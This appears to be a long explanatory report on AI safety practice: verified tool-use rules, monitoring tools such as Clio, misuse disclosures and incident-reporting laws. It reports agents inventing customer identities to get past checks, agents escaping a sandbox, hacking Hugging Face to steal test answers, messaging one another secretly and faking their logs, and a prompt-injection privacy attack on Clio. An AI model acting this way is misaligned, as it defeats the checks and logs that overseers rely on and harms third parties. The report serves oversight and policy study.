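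*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the losses to be prevented and derives rules that a computer can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a meeting and tells a colleague why. To protect the user's privacy, the paper derives a rule that no email may contain information that is private from its recipient, whereas a filter would have to recognise that the appointment was sensitive. A program outside the agent would check every action against four kinds of rule, which block actions, require them, allow them or refer them to the user.

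They built a mathematical model of the system and had software examine every possible sequence of actions up to a certain length. The software quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a series of passed tests because it covers every sequence within the limit. But it applies to a model, not a working product, and it assumes that each piece of information is labeled correctly. If someone marks the appointment as public, the agent can reveal it without breaking any rule.

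STPA takes a lot of expert time, and some analysts now use language models to speed it up. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes hazards that an STPA identified in one such tool, including unrecorded requests to the language model and a report emailed while errors remained unresolved.

### What limits cost

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from aircraft, power stations and other physical systems, and much of it consists of accident reports selected by people who favour the methods. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent may work around its safeguards, for example by splitting an order to avoid approval when it is under pressure to finish a task. This difference matters more for some safeguards than for others. A bank that declines every payment above $2,000 limits the agent's spending however the AI works. But experience with aircraft can't show whether a human reviewer and an AI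 monitor make independent mistakes, because that depends on the AI systems and the people using them.

Limits also make agents less useful, which is one reason developers are reluctant to impose them. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Two small open models were given 165 tasks, such as changing a reservation, with rules such as confirming the customer's identity first. In some versions, a checker reviewed each action and told the agent to try again if the action broke a rule.

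The checker blocked rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The versions with checkers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, so they cost more to run.

This is partly because the models were weak. They often made up a customer's identity to get past the check, and more capable models might recover better from a refusal. The checker also did not fail safe, because after three rejections in a row the system carried out the agent's latest proposal anyway to keep the conversation going. The experiment still shows that stopping a bad action is much easier than getting an agent to find a good one.

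Supporters of limits reply that a company can apply them selectively. Doshi and colleagues would ask users to confirm an action only when it could cause a real loss, since people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend matching human involvement to the consequences and the time available. An AI system that balances a power grid within milliseconds has to act alone inside fixed limits, but a person should approve decisions about how to restore power after a failure. A firm limit can also make an agent more useful. A company may let an agent buy toner without asking if it knows it can lose at most $2,000, but not if the agent could spend the whole budget.

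### Losses that nobody listed

The most serious objection to an analysis that starts from losses is that it produces no constraint against a loss nobody has listed. A team analysing ChatGPT this way might have listed dangerous instructions, leaked conversations and false medical advice, but missed the harm of a chatbot that agrees with everything.

One reply is that there are fewer kinds of loss than causes, and they change less. People have long wanted to protect their lives, money, privacy and reputation, while new ways to damage them appear every year. This reply is convincing for an AI agent that makes purchases, but less convincing for technology that may affect things people have never had to protect, such as the habit of thinking a problem through before asking a machine.

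The results of the analysis also depend heavily on whose losses count. Leveson and Thomas allow managers, regulators or customers to define the losses, and an analysis that relied on managers alone could easily overlook people who never use the product. Doshi and colleagues explicitly include such people. In their calendar example, the other guests at a meeting lose something if nobody tells them it has moved. The developers of the health-care algorithm might have found their mistake by asking patients what they could lose. One obvious answer is being sick and not getting help, so the developers would then have needed to check whether equally sick patients had equal access to the programme.

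Reversible actions and staged release require less foresight, because people only need to recognise a loss when they see it. Neither helps with a permanent loss that nobody imagined. The remaining protection is to give the system less access and power from the start, but this limit also reduces its usefulness the most.

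## Observation of systems in use: monitoring and later review

A company can withdraw an update or reverse an agent's purchase only after somebody notices a problem. Post-deployment monitoring is an organised way to look for problems, and it can find harms that tests missed.

### From a log to an alert

Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day. The company first needs to log the text of each conversation, along with the date, the model version, the tools the chatbot used and any safeguard that was triggered. Without the version number, nobody can later tell whether a problem began with an update. Logging is harder when a product combines several companies' software, because each company may hold only part of the record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, lists scattered logs among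 the barriers to good monitoring.

Nobody can read 10 million conversations a day, so the company takes a sample. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary use but usually misses rare harms. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The company can improve its chances by taking extra conversations from places where harm is more likely, such as a newly released feature, but it has to guess where those places are.

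Detectors can scan every conversation for harms that the company has already named. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors that check a chatbot's replies for signs associated with psychological harm, such as language suggesting that the chatbot has a body. In conversations with AI companions, a language model used as a judge flagged much more of this language than smaller, specially trained detectors did, often in the stage directions of role-play. The judge may have correctly identified kinds of examples that were missing from the smaller detectors' training data, or it may have wrongly treated fiction as literal claims.

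Measures of *drift* track changes over time instead of particular harms. Suppose the chatbot normally refuses 2% of requests. In a weekly random sample of 10,000, chance alone would usually keep the number of refusals between about 170 and 230. If it jumps to 300, something has changed, though the figure doesn't show whether the cause is an update, a new kind of user or the exam season. Drift can reveal a harm nobody listed, but only if the harm moves a tracked number in a direction that looks bad. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users would probably have appeared as a rise in thumbs-ups, which would have looked like an improvement.

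User complaints can also reveal harms that designers did not anticipate, but the users who complain are not representative. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that people would ignore automated surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false belief may be happy with the chatbot and so have no complaint to report.

### One real alert in a thousand

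When a harm is rare, most of what a detector flags can be harmless. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the homework chatbot's conversations is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a second, equally accurate detector that checks only what the first has flagged.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
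|---|---|---|
| Total in one day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| First detector raises an alert | 99 | 99,999 |
| Second detector agrees | 98 | 1,000 |

The first detector raises about 100,000 alerts a day, and only about 1 in 1,000 is real. If a person spent two minutes on each, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Improving the catch rate would hardly help, since even a perfect rate would add only one real alert a day. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

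With the second detector added, about 1 alert in 11 is real, and five people could read all the alerts. But like other layers of defence, the two detectors may share a weakness. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms come from fiction, and the second detector wrongly flags the same texts, about 11,000 alerts remain and only about 1 in 110 is real.

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can also help. A harmless user has a 1% chance of setting off the detector in one conversation, but only a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off in three conversations in a row if the errors are unrelated. The errors are often related, however. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's detectors wrongly flagged discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and someone who plays that game may discuss them every evening. A company that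 automatically banned users who were flagged repeatedly would ban this player.

### Clio and the search for unlisted uses

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for patterns in conversations without requiring anyone to name a harm first, as a detector does, or to choose what to count, as a measure of drift does. A language model first reads each conversation and answers a general question about it, such as what the user wanted help with, leaving out private details. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, the kind of numerical representation that Farsight used to match prompts with news reports. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups by repeatedly assigning each one to the group with the nearest centre and then recalculating the centres. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description. Clio then sorts the groups into broader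 ones, so that analysts can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of narrower ones.

A group called "questions about combining medicines" could appear in the homework chatbot's logs even though nobody had thought to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues put the method's cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing a day's 10 million would cost about $4,900.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio can therefore recover ordinary topics, but isolating a strange one is probably harder.

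Clio's clearest success was exposing a network of automated accounts that were producing spam. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and the network could be detected only by looking across them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. Tamkin and colleagues report that these searches led to better safeguards and some banned accounts, but they don't name any harm found in either case that nobody had expected. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

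Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to find where existing detectors were failing. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where its ratings differed from the detectors' results. The detectors often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play.

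Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, which may do the most harm.

### Outside researchers use the tool

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each use the tool to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations, and it published early results in August. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. A company that relied on that research would have underestimated how much harm a wrong answer could do.

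The three groups were free to publish unflattering findings, but they never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran the searches, checked the results before handing them over, and removed or edited less than 5% of them, mainly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. A badly worded question can produce misleading groupings, and these mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected this had happened.

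Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool tends to overstate harm. When researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, so they should allow the answer "nothing notable". The descriptions also exaggerate, partly because the instructions favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A correct answer that Claude gave without hedging may be grouped under "overconfidence". This bias is tolerable in a search for new problems, where a missed harm is worse than a false lead, but it makes the groups unsuitable for measuring how common a harm is. For that, Anthropic recommends a separate classifier with fixed categories.

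### Searching old records with a new question

A retrospective review applies similar tools to a company's existing records. Someone identifies a kind of harm that nobody was looking for when the conversations took place, writes criteria for recognising it, tests the criteria on human-labelled examples, and searches the archive. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared a health-care algorithm's old scores with patients' medical records, as did Anthropic when it searched its test transcripts for break-ins.

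In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked whether conversations with Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. They rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated a risk as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

One study began with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest. Severe risk to users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where they appeared in about 8%.

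Sharma and colleagues then applied the same questions to older conversations that users had rated, going back to the last quarter of 2024. Moderate and severe risks had become more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people who submit ratings may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. The rated conversations aren't enough to tell which of these changes caused the increase. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks more thumbs-ups than average.

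The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Because the problem is so rare, wrongly rating just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would mean that about two-thirds of the conversations rated severe were mistakes. The first filtering step also dropped about 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

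If the homework company deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't find out next year whether its chatbot gave bad advice about medicines this year. A team that asks a hundred new questions about the same archive should expect a few alarming patterns to appear by chance, so it should check any pattern it finds against conversations it hasn't yet searched.

### What companies have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. All seven are familiar kinds of harm, but some took unfamiliar forms.

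In May 2026 a biology detector blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model instead. It also reached Claude through a service that stores no content, which hid what its users had asked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

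Another investigation exposed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Claude refused when Iranian security units explicitly asked it to profile people, but it often helped the units write surveillance software. In a third case, a buyer for Russian government and defence customers used Claude to find suppliers and draft enquiries that concealed who the goods were for. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane by itself, so a detector that judged requests one at a time would have had little evidence of misuse.

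Companies also depend on outsiders to notice misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling frauds. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, where some victims were receiving messages. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

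These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but they don't show what share it catches. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to report, and neither company can count the operations it missed.

Even a correct alert may not prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had seen no credible and imminent plan. According to DW, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the killer's name became public.

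Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and says it would now report the same account. It should therefore report more real threats, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone. More accurate detectors would ease this tradeoff, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence justifies a call.

### What NIST's experts find missing

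NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran three workshops in April and May 2025 to find out what hinders monitoring. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and grouped both under six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Some of the main difficulties |
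|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect, and correct answers for comparison are often late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How do people and the system affect each other? | Researchers know little about who the users are or how their behaviour changes |
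| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | The rules keep changing, and many organisations don't look for breaches of their own terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Few agreed measures exist, and a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in each case |

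Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which Rao and colleagues suggest may be a sign of neglect. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they don't report how many participants shared each view. The results are therefore useful for identifying problems but provide little evidence of which are most common.

Several of the problems stem from incentives. Customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and a company that publishes its failures risks lawsuits and bad press that its quieter competitors avoid. Bureaucracy also discourages people. One participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies that were exempt from the usual ethics rules.

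Information also fails to reach the people who could use it. A company that builds a model may not know what its customers do with it, and the customers can't see inside the model. Contracts and privacy law may stop either from sharing its logs. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Unexpected effects are especially easy to miss because organisations tend to monitor what they can already measure. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. The homework company can quickly count refusals, but it would have to follow pupils for years to learn whether they are losing the ability to write an essay. Its logs would not show that such a study was needed.

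### Lessons at somebody's expense

Monitoring usually finds a harm after it has hurt someone. Its supporters accept this but doubt that there is always an alternative. Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue in *Safe beyond sale* that nobody can reliably anticipate many of AI's harms before release, and point out that regulators monitor medicines after approval for much the same reason. If testing misses a harm that affects 20 people a day, a company that notices it after two days will have harmed 40 people, while one that takes a month will have harmed 600.

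This is a good argument for fast monitoring of harms that people can survive and repair. Monitoring is little help against a catastrophe, where the first case may be the only one, and even smaller harms can continue after they are discovered. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. It banned the consultant, but the platform still runs on other models inside the country. The lesson may help Anthropic refuse the next such project, but it does not help people in Mali.

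Many harms never appear in logs. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice and regrets it has little reason to come back and say so. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and they treat this as a minimum. Logs also omit the experiences of people who never use the system, such as a user's colleague whom a chatbot has called a narcissist. Interviews, surveys and outside records can fill some of these gaps. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* prioritizes comparing detectors' results with independent assessments of how users fared, which would also show whether the detectors measure anything that matters.

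Anyone can run a copy of an openly released model on their own computer, which makes such models, in the words of one workshop participant, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Not everyone runs them privately, though, and Stein and Dunlop point out that cloud companies and application developers also hold information about how people use AI. A messaging service can spot a fraud whichever model wrote the messages. Developers could also offer a model through their own service for a few months before releasing it openly, and watch what happens. None of these measures would detect a determined user such as the intelligence service in Mali.

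### How much a company may read

People who confide most in a chatbot may be harmed most if somebody reads their conversations. Stein and Dunlop worry particularly about governments scanning what citizens say to AI systems. To protect privacy, Clio shows analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations, leaves out small groups and uses a model to remove private information. But Anthropic turns off some of these protections when it investigates misuse, so that a few authorised staff can trace a pattern to particular accounts.

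*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that the protections can also fail. An attacker who knows a person's age, sex and one symptom can try to learn the diagnosis by writing many decoy conversations that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with that person's conversation. The decoys contain hidden instructions for the model that describes the group to reveal the illness. On a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack recovered the diagnosis in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave one.

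Anthropic considers such an attack possible but very impractical. The attacker would have to plant decoys without knowing when a study would take place or what it would ask, and enough of them would have to end up in the random sample. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results of the 2026 studies and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the specialists didn't test this. They are right about the gap in the test, but sampling also protects the target, whose conversation has only a 1% chance of being included if a study uses 1% of conversations.

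*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative that uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the likelihood of any result. This is much stronger than relying on a model to leave out names, but it also prevents a harm found in a single conversation from standing out. A frightened child's message, for example, would be hidden even from people who might help. A company could use such a tool to study broad patterns and keep a separate, tightly controlled process for emergencies, but that process would still require a person or program to read private conversations.

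### Harms that monitoring suits

Monitoring works best when a harm is common, leaves a trace in records that somebody can examine, and does damage slowly enough for people to respond. Several of the harms described so far meet only some of these conditions.

| Harm | How well monitoring suits it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Well. The flattery is in every log and the company can restore the old model, provided it doesn't treat approval as proof of quality |
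| Many accounts cooperate to produce spam | Well, if the company compares accounts |
| An algorithm underestimates Black patients' needs | Only if someone can compare its scores with medical records |
| A child mentions abuse during homework | Poorly at first, because the rest of the conversation looks ordinary. A retrospective review could find earlier cases once someone knew to look |
| An agent runs up a $50,000 bill within an hour | Poorly if a person has to respond. An automatic spending cap is faster |
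| A state runs a surveillance system on its own computers | Hardly at all after the system is built |
| Someone releases an engineered virus | Only during the preparations. Afterwards it is too late |

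## Incident reports and external oversight: what the record shows

A company that monitors its own product works from its own records and chooses what to publish, but outsiders have other records. Researchers exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm because they could compare its scores with patients' medical results, and OpenAI began investigating a fraud network in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

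Outsiders also have less to gain from silence. A company that admits a failure may face lawsuits and lose customers, while a university researcher can build a career on finding the same failure. That gives researchers, journalists and campaigners some reason to exaggerate, so somebody has to check their findings too. Outsiders also miss many failures. After Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, the first two companies it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

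Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but these laws contributed very little to what the public learned about the 2026 break-ins. That information came from independent researchers and from announcements by AI companies, the victims and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published in September 2026.

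### How medicine and aviation collect reports

More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. In 1938 Congress responded with a law that made manufacturers provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it also made them report harmful reactions. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on this history to argue for a similar system for AI.

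An *adverse-event report* describes something that went wrong when people used a product. A doctor whose patient develops a rash can report it even if nobody had listed rashes as a side effect, and does not have to prove that the drug caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore watch for risks without naming them first. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, including these four:

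| System | Who reports | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System | Manufacturers must; doctors and patients may | Doctors who report voluntarily have a shield against civil lawsuits |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Anyone in aviation may | A shield against civil lawsuits and against FAA penalties, such as losing a licence |
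| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and air traffic controllers must | Limited; analysts use reports without names |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | None |

In the second system, pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to suspend their licences. Gailmard and colleagues credit the arrangement with making people in aviation more willing to discuss mistakes.

To find an unexpected side effect among thousands of reports, analysts can compare a product with others of its kind. Suppose 20 of 400 reports about a homework chatbot mention medicines, against 100 of 10,000 reports about other chatbots. The *proportional reporting ratio* is:

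(20 / 400) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

The share of reports that mention medicines is five times as high for the homework chatbot as for the other product. Analysts can calculate this without knowing how many people use either product. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the chatbot is dangerous, because a news story about medicines might have prompted the reports. Analysts cannot make this comparison if the reporting form lists ten kinds of harm and puts everything else under "other". A form meant to catch unanticipated harms therefore needs a space where people can describe what happened in their own words.

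Outsiders can help with this analysis. In a project called RADAR, academics investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that clinical trials and the FDA's routine surveillance had missed.

Gailmard and colleagues would require AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and let users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. They would start with a narrow set because too many minor reports could make the serious ones hard to find. They would also send reports to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would receive reports of medical device failures.

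The older systems show that reporting on this scale is practical, but chatbots may be harder to cover than medicines. Doctors are trained to recognise a bad reaction, whereas someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a poor decision may never realise that the chatbot contributed to it. Someone must also be paid to read the reports. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was 400 times as large.

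### Why incident counts do not give rates

The AI Incident Database, which Farsight and RiskLens used as a source of past failures, is the best-known public collection of AI harms. Much of it comes from news reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the database to study how AI causes harm in practice and identified six mechanisms. Someone who examined only the model would miss two of them: people failing to supervise a system properly, and organisations integrating a system poorly into their work.

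CSET also found that harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many incidents involved simple programs built for one purpose, and laws that cover only the most powerful models don't apply to them. Such a law would not cover the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost.

CSET's finding is a useful warning about where harm has occurred, but weaker evidence about which systems are riskier. Simple programs have been in use for longer and in many more places, so they would account for many of the incidents even if each were quite safe. The finding also describes the past. The agents that reached Hugging Face did so by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which a less capable model could hardly have done.

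CSET reports that incidents have surged and suggests that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. The number of incidents alone doesn't show whether they are. Suppose a database gains 120 incidents in a year when people have 1 billion conversations with chatbots, and 360 the next year, when they have 4 billion. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 0.12 to 0.09 per million conversations. Those rates are comparable only if journalists noticed the same share of incidents in both years. If they noticed twice the share in the second year, the true rate fell by more than half.

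Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that official reporting systems have the same limit, since no one can estimate the probability of a harm without figures on use. A regulator could ask AI companies for those figures. News reports would still be useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists, because one clear case is enough.

### OpenAI's agents and the Californian threshold

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging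 Face to steal the answers to the test.

The agents also left one another secret messages on a board that about 1,200 of them found, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Brandon Pho of Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. Some faked parts of their own activity logs.

A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August an official from that office told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

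Arnold and Llerena had already shown in July why it might not. The law defines four kinds of critical incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if several conditions hold at once.

| Condition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear in July; investigators later reported the faked logs |
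| It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | Probably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking and did not plan an attack on a real company |
| The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Hardest to establish, because nobody was injured and the financial losses were limited |

The evidence of faked logs came from an outside investigation that OpenAI had allowed but California had not required. The investigators published it only after the official had testified. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting conditional on whether a model was deceptive or unusually dangerous, even though officials need a report to find that out.

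The bill originally set a lower threshold, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but he has a stake in the answer and nobody can test his claim.

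### Other states, Europe and Washington

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that an early version of New York's bill could cover events that had not yet caused harm. New York's final law and Illinois's law both define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, so all three states would probably have treated the Hugging Face breach the same way.

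OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. But GovAI points out that European rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Other developers may therefore repeat a mistake that regulators already know about.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's disclosures prompted a White House reporting mandate, according to Curi and colleagues' account of the visa forms. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set federal rules for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would override state laws on those subjects. Whether it would improve on the state laws depends mainly on where it sets the threshold for an incident.

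### When the threshold is a list of harms

California's law requires reports only of AI failures that involve injury, death, very expensive damage or certain kinds of deception. It does not cover other harms, however surprising or widespread they are. It would almost certainly not have covered ChatGPT's flattering update or the false police tip, and Mission Local reports that it did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Legislators had to choose which harms to include in advance, as a company does when it trains a filter on particular kinds of harmful text, and a legislature takes much longer to add a new kind.

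The FDA classifies a drug reaction partly by whether it is *unexpected*, meaning that nobody has observed or documented it before. Regulators can apply this criterion without listing possible reactions in advance. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar approach for AI, in which reports would cover whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. A mass escape by cooperating agents would clearly qualify.

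OpenAI's flattering update is harder to classify. Researchers had documented sycophancy in 2022, so the company could have called the behaviour expected, even though the size of the change surprised its own staff. A company that wants to avoid reporting can describe almost any failure as a known limitation. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking whether the company tested for the behaviour before release, because testing leaves a record.

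Another solution is to require reports of near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape even if someone had stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Regulators would not need to predict what an escaped agent might do, because developers would have to report any escape.

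Near-miss reporting still requires some foresight, since people have to see that an event could have ended badly. They can easily recognise a near miss when an agent has internet access that nobody gave it, but they may not see one when a chatbot agrees a little more with a lonely user each week.

Broader rules also produce more reports. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four serious incidents, and no regulator could read that many reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically, combine similar ones, and give immediate notice only in emergencies.

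### GovAI's seven proposals

Near misses come first in GovAI's list of changes to the state and European rules. Events from 2026 illustrate the need for each.

| Proposal | A case that illustrates it |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California's threshold depends mostly on actual harm |
| Include training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies during tests |
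| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided what investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public had to wait five days to learn whose |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found a January break-in among stored transcripts in August |
| Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after it disclosed the breach |
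| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

The last proposal is among the best supported by evidence. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It did so voluntarily, and a less careful company might have waited until someone asked.

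GovAI's list suits cases where agents escape or attack, which is natural for a brief written that September. It would be less useful for harms that build up slowly among millions of users. The voluntary reports that Gailmard and colleagues propose seem more promising for those harms, particularly if teachers, doctors and relatives can file them as well as users.

### Compliance on paper

A reporting law achieves little if companies ignore it or file uninformative reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, which would not show how hard the sandbox was to escape or how quickly OpenAI noticed.

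In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint shows how outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published promises, though it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

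That gives companies an incentive to promise less. Under SB 53, companies largely design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. It also concludes that California must build its capacity to assess models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Without that capacity, the state must mostly take companies' claims on trust. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored have no process for finding new kinds of risk, and even perfect verification of a company's claims would not count that as a failure.

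Written procedures may also fail in use. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, that it had formal plans for AI safety incidents, with staff on call and rules for escalating problems. By its own account, OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The plans did not prevent the attack, though they may have shortened the response once OpenAI recognised it.

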